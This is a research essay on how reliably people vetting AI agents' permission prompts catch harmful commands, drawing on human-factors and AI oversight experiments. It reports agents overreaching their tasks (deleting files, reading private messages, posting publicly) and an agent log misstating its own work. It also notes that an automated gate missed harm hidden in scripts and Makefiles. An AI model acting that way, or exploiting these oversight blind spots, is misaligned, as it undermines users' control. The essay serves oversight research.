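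Gopstein and colleagues started with code known to be confusing, so their results don't show how often people misread ordinary code. But the confusing patterns are common. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) reports an average of one of 15 such patterns every 23 lines in 14 of the most popular open-source C and C++ projects. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) reports that bug fixes are 1.25 times as likely as other changes to remove such a pattern. That correlation is modest and doesn't prove that the patterns caused the bugs.

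The effect also appears in other languages. In *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, Langhout and Aniche (2021) tested 132 computer science students on 14 patterns. On 7 of them, students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make mistakes than on equivalent code without the pattern. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) describes similar results for Python, where the patterns made code harder to understand and required more visual effort.

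When the students in the Java experiment also compared the two versions of each piece of code, they found the version with the pattern more confusing or less readable for 10 of the 14 patterns. This is encouraging, because a reviewer who notices that a command is confusing can ask for a clearer one. However, the students could see both versions. A permission prompt shows only one, and a reviewer who confidently misreads it has no reason to ask for another.

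### Accuracy on longer expressions

In *An Empirical Study on the Impact of String Interpolation on Program Readability*, Ogenrwot, Businge and Stefik (2026) measured how accuracy and speed change as an expression gets longer. They compared two ways of inserting values into text. Concatenation joins pieces with plus signs, as in `"Hello, " + name + "!"`, while interpolation puts the value inside the text, as in `"Hello, {name}!"`. The shell also uses interpolation, for example to fill in `$HOME` in `"$HOME/notes"`.

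The 314 participants, mostly undergraduates, each did 16 tasks in which they read an expression and chose which of four texts it would produce. They had no time limit, saw an explanation of the notation and could repeat the practice tasks as often as they liked. On average they took about 24 seconds per task and answered 90.6% correctly.

| Type of task | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
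| Fastest interpolation task, with two values | 12.1 seconds | 95.8% |
| Interpolation with more than four values | 27.9 seconds | 86.9% |
| Concatenation with more than four values, first task | 45.6 seconds | 81.3% |
| Concatenation with more than four values, second task | 33.9 seconds | 82.5% |

Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If a share *k* of the participants know the answer and the rest pick one of the four options at random, the share of correct answers is

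k + (1 − k)/4

For the hardest task, where 81.3% were correct, this gives a *k* of about 75%. So perhaps a quarter of the participants could not work out a one-line expression, even with no time limit.

However, that task had an unusual rule that kept the parentheses and some of the quotation marks in the correct answer as ordinary characters. In languages such as Java, parentheses in that position group parts of a calculation and don't appear in the result. Some participants may have chosen wrong answers because they followed the rules of a language they knew. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns that misleading names can similarly lead people to a wrong answer even when the code itself isn't hard.

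Such traps make an experiment harder to interpret, but people who review commands face them too. A Makefile target that deletes source code can be misleadingly named `clean`, and someone used to other programs might misread `find`. An experiment that removed every trap would measure how well people can read code, but would underestimate how often they misread it in practice.

People also misjudged what they read well. Participants were slower with concatenation, but 94 of the 170 whose comments Ogenrwot and colleagues analyzed found it more readable, often because they were used to it. A user may likewise find a command easy to read more because it is familiar than because they understand it.

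### Searching code for security flaws

People find it easier to work out what a line of code produces than to notice a problem in it when nobody has told them where to look. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none of the developers found all seven.

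Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. This suggests that they differed partly in how readily they called something a flaw. Similarly, a reviewer can catch more of an agent's harmful commands just by refusing more often.

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues asked 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review code that failed to check its input properly. Participants found the flaw more often when the code made a possible attack visible. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability. Many found it on the second attempt, but 60 of the 146 still did not.

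Some participants missed the flaw because they had not been looking for that kind of problem, and they found it once they were warned. Others could not find it even when they knew it was there, and would have needed more knowledge or a different display.

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues tested whether instructions could help reviewers who weren't looking for vulnerabilities. In their experiment with 150 participants, asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve the results, even when the list was tailored to the code.

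A permission prompt that reads "Do you want to proceed?" contains no instruction to look for harm. These results suggest that a direct request to check for harm could help. They offer less support for checklists, such as the five questions in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. But the effect of an instruction could fade when someone sees it on every prompt, all day, and an experiment in which each person reviews a single change can't show whether it does.

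### What experience improves

Experience made a large difference to writing pipelines. Doane, Polson and Kintsch write in *Design Issues for Graphical UNIX User Interfaces* that it takes people more than five years to begin composing new, complex Unix commands fluently. Experience should help with reading too, since experts have seen more commands and know more of the rules that `find` and other programs follow.

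Experience helped much less in other tasks. Each extra year of programming experience saved participants in the string experiment only 0.42 seconds per task. At that rate, five more years would save about two seconds on a task that took 24. The participants were mostly students with a few years of experience at most, so the result may not hold for professionals. But Edmundson and colleagues, who hired developers, also found that more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate.

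The kind of experience may matter more than the amount. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, how often people reviewed code affected whether they detected the flaw. A developer who has written software for ten years but rarely checks other people's code for security problems may have little practice at what a permission prompt requires. Clicking through hundreds of harmless prompts also gives little practice, because users seldom learn whether they missed something.

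### From program code to permission prompts

In some ways, a command should be easier to check than the code in these experiments. It is usually much shorter than a web application, so the reviewer has less to search. Many commands are also as simple as `rm notes.txt` and contain no confusing pattern. The failure rates from security reviews would therefore be a poor estimate of how often people misread commands.

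In other ways, a command is harder to read. Ogenrwot and colleagues explained their two symbols to participants before testing them, but nobody explains the shell's symbols to a user before a prompt appears, and each program adds its own options. Shell commands also often consist of abbreviations, while program code tends to contain descriptive names and comments.

The largest difference is probably time. At 100 prompts a day, which is within the range Anthropic estimates, a user who spent 24 seconds on each would spend 40 minutes reading them. Many users are therefore likely to read faster than the participants in these experiments and make more mistakes.

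A hypothetical reviewer who gets each of the four steps of vetting right 90% of the time would catch about 66% of harmful commands. If a long expression lowered the reviewer's success rate at parsing to 75%, that share would fall to about 55%. Nobody knows the real parsing success rate for shell commands.

Researchers could easily measure how well people read commands by showing them a list of files and a command, such as one of the two `find` commands, and asking which files would remain after it ran. They could vary the length of the command and the time allowed to find out which commands people can read as fast as they answer prompts.

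## Whether reviewers catch a harmful request: controlled experiments

Reading tests measure what people can work out when a researcher asks them to, but a permission prompt interrupts other work, and users can answer it without reading it. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous command under those conditions.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

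Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a study environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study was about. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

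The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many sessions, chance alone is unlikely to have moved the testers' figure by more than about two percentage points.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

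| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have caught few of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that auto mode stopped alone. Commands that auto mode failed to recognize as dangerous were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

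Auto mode's 89% applies only to commands of this kind. When Wu and colleagues hid the harm inside scripts and Makefiles, auto mode blocked almost none of the commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji et al., 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed a significantly larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported earlier.

Anthropic doesn't list the commands it used, but auto mode's high score suggests that the danger in most of them was visible. Conditions were therefore favorable for catching harmful commands by reading their exact text, but the testers still approved 86% of them.

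### The fall during a session

The testers did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If it didn't, the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, testers who approved prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them, which would exaggerate the fall.

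The overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so most testers must have seen the command fairly early. If no group did better than 17%, at most about 28% of testers can have seen it after 50 prompts. Someone who answers 100 prompts in one session would answer half of them after the 50th, and so might catch fewer than 13.6% of harmful commands.

The fall also suggests which of the four steps of vetting failed. A reviewer who got each step right about 61% of the time would catch roughly 14% of harmful commands, and so would one who looked properly at 15% of the prompts and handled over 90% of those correctly. The second pattern fits the fall better, because people don't forget how the shell works during a session. If the testers' ability to understand and judge commands stayed constant, the share of prompts they looked at properly late in a session was about 30% of the share early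 on (5/17).

### What the experiment leaves open

All the testers saw the same display, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more or fewer dangerous commands from a plain description. Answering that requires giving different groups different displays, as Hossain and colleagues did with 80 people.

The testers were also not working on their own projects. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a prompt, and may notice a wrong folder that a stranger would miss. The testers may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could do real harm. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and a command swapped in from outside should be easier to notice than one that results from the agent's own mistake and resembles the rest of its work.

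It is unclear how much the testers knew about the shell. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article and "paid developers" in a chart caption.

The most serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. The testers approved 86.4% of unsafe prompts. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in daily work, they approved harmless prompts about 11 percentage points more often than unsafe ones. If they refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, they approved both kinds equally often and did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

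Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons why someone might refuse few harmful prompts. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence of harm they need before they refuse. If H is the share of harmful prompts a person refuses and F is the share of harmless prompts they refuse, then

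sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who refuses 89% of harmful prompts and 11% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of 0. A reviewer who refuses 69% of harmful prompts and 2.3% of harmless ones has the same d′ but a c of about 0.75. Both reviewers distinguish harmful from harmless prompts equally well, but the second needs more evidence before refusing.

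The fall from 17% to 5% could come from either cause. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.93 to 0.24, which would mean they almost stopped telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. But if their refusal rate for harmless prompts fell from 3% to 0.5%, their d′ did not change, and they only became more reluctant to refuse anything. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) criticizes research on attention for the same omission, because detection rates alone don't separate attention from a person's readiness to respond.

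### Yan's experiment with plain-language requests

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides both rates. In its experiment, 113 people with no background in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took or proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the participants' assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach.

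Participants saw plain-language descriptions of actions rather than commands. Each description included the data, recipient or amount involved, as in "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass." This removed most of the difficulty of reading a request and working out its effect, so participants mainly had to judge whether the action fit the task.

The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, meaning actions nobody had asked for, and approved 94.1% of the necessary actions. They could clearly tell the two kinds of action apart, since their approval rates differed by 54 percentage points, but they still approved about 40% of the overreach.

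A second group of 35 people set standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, they chose whether the assistant could always do it, had to ask first, or could never do it. The table shows how often each group approved the overreach when a prompt appeared.

| Action beyond the task | Approval for every action | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
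| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

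Excluding the airport call, the people who were asked to approve each action allowed 32% of the overreach instead of 40%. Many participants may have wanted the call because it cost nothing and seemed useful. They may also have allowed it because it was the first overreach they saw, before the assistant had given them a reason to be suspicious. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the call came first for everybody.

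If participants wanted the call, approving it was hardly a mistake. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not require it, whether or not the user would welcome it, so not all of the 40% should count as failures of review.

### Why standing rules blocked less

In Yan's experiment, people who wrote standing rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who decided on each action individually. The difference was 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points).

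Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask me first" instead of deciding in advance whether to allow an action. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group still led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of those 199. Rules that always allowed an action let through another 15, and rules that never allowed it blocked the other 31.

The rules themselves therefore did little harm. This group blocked only 40% of the overreach because participants approved two thirds of the overreach prompts they saw. If they had approved prompts at the same rate as the participants who were asked about every action, they would have blocked about 61%, slightly more than that group did.

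Why they approved so many is unclear. Participants who chose "never" did not see those prompts, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the whole difference, because even if participants would have refused all 46 actions that their rules settled, they would have approved 54% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the other group. They don't seem to have rushed either, since they took about 9 seconds per prompt, while people who approved every action took about 8. Setting rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

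Late in the study, Yan added participants only to the standing-rules group, which broke the random assignment. But the result was similar among the 94 people who joined before then, with a difference of 25.0 percentage points.

In a third group, of 44 participants, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and asked the participant about the other 10, which included all seven cases of overreach. A prompt was therefore a fairly strong sign of trouble, and Yan had told participants that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fit the request. They still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the people who saw a prompt for every action.

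### Rare targets

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach. This gap can't be attributed to Yan's use of plain language, because the two experiments differed in almost everything else. Anthropic's testers were doing other work and saw one dangerous prompt in a session, whereas Yan's participants only had to supervise, and 7 of their 18 prompts concerned overreach.

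Reviewers could miss far more of the dangerous prompts when such prompts are rare. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target in a display. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

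Experts also miss more targets when the targets are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists reviewed the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists airport screeners and drivers among the people who miss rare targets.

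People miss even rarer targets more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches in a game where players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

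Wolfe and Van Wert, as summarized by Kunar and colleagues, proposed two reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People give up searching sooner, and they raise their criterion, so they need more evidence before they report a target. Their sensitivity, d′, generally stays the same.

Raising the criterion is partly sensible. Let p be the share of prompts that are harmful. A reviewer who wants to minimize the total cost of mistakes should refuse a prompt when

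P(text | harmful) / P(text | harmless) > [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a wrong approval)

The left side is the probability that a harmful proposal produces such a text, divided by the probability that a harmless one does. If 1% of prompts are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, this ratio has to exceed 99 to justify refusing. If a wrong approval is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the ratio only has to exceed 1. A reviewer who considers how rare harm is but not how bad it is will approve far too much.

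### Does the effect need feedback?

Users seldom learn whether a command they approved was harmful, which may affect how well they catch harmful ones. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 participants who were told after each search whether they had been right missed more Ts in the 20% condition. For another 98 participants, who got no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses but led to more reports of Ts that were not there. Cox suggests that people without feedback may suspect they are missing targets and so become more willing to report one.

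If this carried over to permission prompts, users would refuse more harmless commands as harmful ones became rarer. But in another experiment without feedback, participants missed more targets when 10% of the displays contained one than when 50% did (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Dangerous commands probably make up less than 10% of those in ordinary use, so the second experiment is closer to permission prompts than the first, though neither used prompts or text.

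Dewis and colleagues also asked their 60 participants, after a quarter of the searches, whether they had been thinking about the task. Participants' minds wandered more when targets were rare, and they were less accurate when their minds wandered. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, partly because so much earlier research supports one.

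### The decline of attention over time

Attention can also fade during a long task. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth later had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more of these double jumps after the first half hour.

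*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on this decline. Mackworth reduced or removed it by interrupting the observers with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that a permission prompt that only reminds people to read carefully probably won't help much.

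Researchers still disagree about what declines. Many early studies found that observers' criterion rose while their sensitivity stayed the same. A later analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell as well, with an average standardized effect size of 0.71. Klein and Feltmate add that observers may stop attending to the display for a while. They would then report fewer real targets and fewer false ones, which is hard to distinguish from a rise in the criterion combined with a fall in sensitivity. Reviewers who approved prompts without reading them would produce the same pattern.

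The decline is less certain in real work. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women. The experts worked at their own pace and took breaks when they liked. Over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours, the share of cancers they detected did not fall. Their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%.

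Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of this question in real work. One reported that radar operators' performance declined after 30 to 45 minutes, and another found a small fall in cancer detection in Norway. The other two, of radar operators and airport baggage screeners, found no decline.

### How well these causes fit the two experiments

Fading attention could explain why the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they approved 83% of those that appeared early, before they had time to tire. They would have missed most of the commands even if their attention had never faded.

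The low-prevalence effect can explain both the poor start and the fall. CREST's *Detecting rare targets* says that people's expectation of how often a target will appear builds up slowly and depends more on long-term experience than on recent events. Testers who had used coding agents before may have arrived with long experience of harmless prompts.

Each harmless prompt in the session would then lower their expectation further. Suppose a reviewer who has seen n harmless prompts and no harmful ones uses Laplace's rule, which puts the chance that the next is harmful at 1/(n + 2). If wrongly approving and wrongly refusing are equally bad, the reviewer should refuse only when the evidence is at least n + 1 times as likely to appear in a harmful prompt as in a harmless one. That threshold rises from 6 after five prompts to 51 after fifty. Real people don't calculate this way, but the example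 shows that a session of harmless prompts can make refusals much rarer even if reviewers don't get tired.

Habituation, which researchers have measured in responses to security warnings, would also produce a fall. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in code review. People who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents asked for changes in 11.2% of their earlier reviews and 5.6% of their later ones.

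Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Anthropic's testers did much worse than people in most search experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers miss 40% or more of rare targets, and the game players missed 73% of the rarest items. The testers missed 83% even early in a session. People in a search experiment know they are searching and what the target looks like, but nobody had told the testers to look for dangerous commands. An instruction like that greatly helped the code reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study.

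Fading attention and the rarity of overreach do not explain Yan's results well. The whole study took participants about 11 minutes, which left little time for attention to fade, and they approved the first overreach more often than any later one. Overreach was also common. It made up 39% of the prompts for people whose assistant asked about every action and 70% for those whose assistant asked only when unsure, yet the second group approved slightly more of it. Most of these participants probably read the requests and decided to allow them. If so, they failed at the last step, judging whether an action fit the task.

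### Whether practice with rare targets helps

If people miss dangerous commands because they never expect one, showing them more dangerous commands might help. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of searches where targets were frequent and people got feedback, though it also made people report more targets that were not there.

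Kunar and colleagues found the same trade-off when they misled people about their performance. Participants who were told they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the supposed average, missed fewer afterward but raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell cancers from normal cases did not change. In another of their experiments, stressing the task's medical importance reduced the number of cancers people missed.

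Airport security already adds images of simulated threats to the ones that screeners inspect. A harness could similarly add fake dangerous commands to its permission prompts, since Anthropic's experiment shows that it can display a dangerous command without running it. The harness could immediately tell users when they had approved a fake command. They would probably also refuse harmless commands more often.

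## Which displays improve reviewers' decisions

Practice with fake threats mostly makes people more willing to refuse. A better display might instead help them tell harmful actions from harmless ones, because it can show facts that the command leaves out. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions.

### Four displays compared

Each participant judged 12 proposals, half of them harmful, and used one of four displays throughout:

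- a short description of the action, as in a conventional prompt
- the description plus the exact arguments, such as the file to send and its recipient
- all of that plus the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done, in order of time
- the same facts as the log, arranged around a statement of the action's consequences, with links to the events that support it

The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, but no shell commands. Most people can read a file name and a recipient far more easily than a shell pipeline.

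One proposal was the request to send report.csv to an outside auditor. The request looks ordinary, but the file contains raw invoice rows, and the user had told the agent to send only summary totals. With linked consequences, the reviewer saw a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and would now transfer it to the auditor. The statement did not call this a violation, so the reviewer still had to notice the conflict with the user's instruction. The log contained the same facts, but the reviewer had to find the earlier step and connect it to the attachment.

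| | Short description | Exact arguments | Full log | Linked consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
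| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

The workload score is participants' own rating of how demanding the task was. The Brier score is the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25.

Participants with more information approved fewer harmful proposals and had a better sense of when they were right. They also approved slightly fewer harmless proposals, and participants who saw linked consequences took about twice as long as those who saw a short description. Unsafe approvals were 31 percentage points lower with linked consequences than with a short description, a difference too large to be chance. The 95% interval for this difference would be 19 to 43 points if every decision were independent.

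### The gain from exact arguments

For permission prompts, the most relevant comparison is between the short description and the exact arguments. Participants approved 66 of 120 harmful proposals with the description alone and 52 of 120 when they also saw the arguments, a fall of 11.7 points. If every decision were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.550 × 0.450/120 + 0.433 × 0.567/120) ≈ 0.064

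or 6.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about −1 to 24 points. The exact arguments may have helped a great deal or not at all.

The true interval is probably wider, because each person judged six harmful proposals and a careless person is likely to approve several. Even if the decisions were independent, an experiment would need about 48 people per display, instead of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

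On the other hand, the experiment may understate how much exact details help. Only a third of the harmful proposals broke the user's rules in a way that was visible in the action itself. The others were harmful because of earlier steps. If the 14 fewer approvals all came from that third, the exact arguments lowered unsafe approvals in that group by 35 points. Hossain and colleagues don't break down the results for these two displays, so the real figure could be much smaller.

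The short-description and exact-arguments displays also omitted the user's instructions. People at work know roughly what they asked for, so they might do better with these displays than the participants did. The full-log display restated the instructions, which may account for as much of the further 10.8-point fall as the log itself. A harness could easily repeat the user's request above each command, but this experiment can't show how much that alone would help.

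### Sensitivity and readiness to refuse

The sensitivity index d′ helps show whether participants became better at telling the proposals apart or just refused more. With the short description, participants refused 45.0% of the harmful proposals and 8.3% of the harmless ones, which gives

d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.083) = −0.13 + 1.38 ≈ 1.26

The table also gives the criterion c, which is lower when people need less evidence to refuse.

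| Display | d′ | c | Correct choices between a harmful and a harmless proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | 0.75 | 81% |
| Exact arguments | 1.45 | 0.56 | 85% |
| Full log | 1.60 | 0.35 | 87% |
| Linked consequences | 1.77 | 0.19 | 90% |

The last column shows how often a reviewer would be right on an easier task, picking out the harmful proposal when shown one harmful and one harmless proposal side by side. In the standard model, the share of correct choices is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. A reviewer with a d′ of zero would be right half the time.

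Sensitivity rose with each display, but participants also became more inclined to refuse proposals in general. If participants who saw linked consequences had refused only 8.3% of the harmless proposals, as those who saw the short description did, their d′ of 1.77 implies that they would have approved about 35% of the harmful ones. So about 20 points of the 31-point drop in approvals of harmful proposals came from better discrimination, and the other 11 from a greater readiness to refuse.

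The rise in d′ is also less certain than the fall in unsafe approvals. Even assuming the decisions are independent, the 95% interval for the increase from 1.26 to 1.77 runs from about 0 to 1.1.

### The same facts in a different order

Participants who saw the full log and those who saw linked consequences had the same facts, so comparing them tests only how the facts were arranged. After statistical adjustment, linked consequences lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. There is slightly better evidence that linked consequences helped people decide faster, saving about five seconds per decision, though the interval barely excludes zero.

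Linked consequences seemed to help most in long tasks. When the agent had taken 12 steps, participants approved 13 of 60 harmful proposals with linked consequences and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with each display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may compress such a chain too much, and that a step-by-step derivation might work better.

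The richer displays take too long to use for every action. At these median times, reviewing 100 prompts a day would take 27 minutes with short descriptions, 39 with exact arguments, 55 with linked consequences and 64 with full logs. Participants had good reason to spend that time because half of the proposals in the experiment were harmful. A user who sees one harmful proposal in a thousand has much less reason to spend it, so a harness would probably have to reserve the richer displays for a few actions that could do serious damage.

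### Faster review without more errors caught

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its steps as text, with summaries and screenshots.

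The first study used this existing display. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the affected participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant read the log and believed it.

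For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. Participants used them to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

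Each summary had its own three tasks, so some of these differences may be due to some tasks being easier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the checklist promising enough to build a new display around it. The display linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps and screenshots, and marked whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it unresolved.

In the third study, 12 new participants judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the percentages and averages in the paper.

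| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they found the same number as before. The two extra correct judgments came from people who no longer rejected right answers. With so few participants, the interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

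That rise could matter for permission prompts, because someone who is unsure about a command may refuse it or ask the agent a question, while someone who is wrongly confident in it will approve it. With more information, participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment became better at judging their own accuracy, but those in the Microsoft study became more confident in their mistakes. The source of the information may explain the difference. Hossain and colleagues showed statements that were always correct. The Microsoft researchers based their checklist on the agent's own account and marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong.

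### How a summary hides the step that failed

A summary usually describes the agent's plan, which can be sound even when one step has gone wrong. In the aquarium task, the summary might be that the agent looked up the daily prices, added up the cost of four visits and compared the total with the cost of annual passes. The summary would be the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

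A reviewer who sees only that summary can't tell the right answer from the wrong one, just as a reviewer who sees only `make clean && make` can't tell which Makefile it will use. In the second Microsoft study, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants did worst with the flowchart, which focused most on the process.

Showing every step would reveal the guess, but participants found the full record long and repetitive. They also struggled with summaries that left out the process, because they could not tell how the parts fitted together. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore favor an overview of the outcome with links to the details. They also want the display to include what the agent failed to find, which a list of its actions tends to omit.

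For a shell command, a summary of the process might be "Cleaned and rebuilt the project," while a summary of the outcome might be "Deleted 14 files in `src/`." Someone who doesn't know the shell could spot a problem from the outcome summary.

### Trial runs and staged changes

A diff shows that kind of outcome in full, but the harness can produce one only after the command has run. For the user to review the diff before any real file changes, the command must first run somewhere safe.

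Horowitz and Heer describe a Linux tool called `try` that does this. The user types `try` in front of a command. The command can then read the real files, but the tool diverts its writes to a separate place. When the command finishes, `try` lists the files it changed, and the user decides whether to apply the changes. For `make clean && make`, the list would contain only build files if the Makefile is harmless, but would include the whole source folder if the Makefile deletes it.

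Holding changes back in this way is called staging. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) apply it to an agent's whole session in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Their system, YoloFS, keeps every file change separate from the real files until the user commits or discards it. The agent cannot commit its own changes, but snapshots after each command let it go back to an earlier state.

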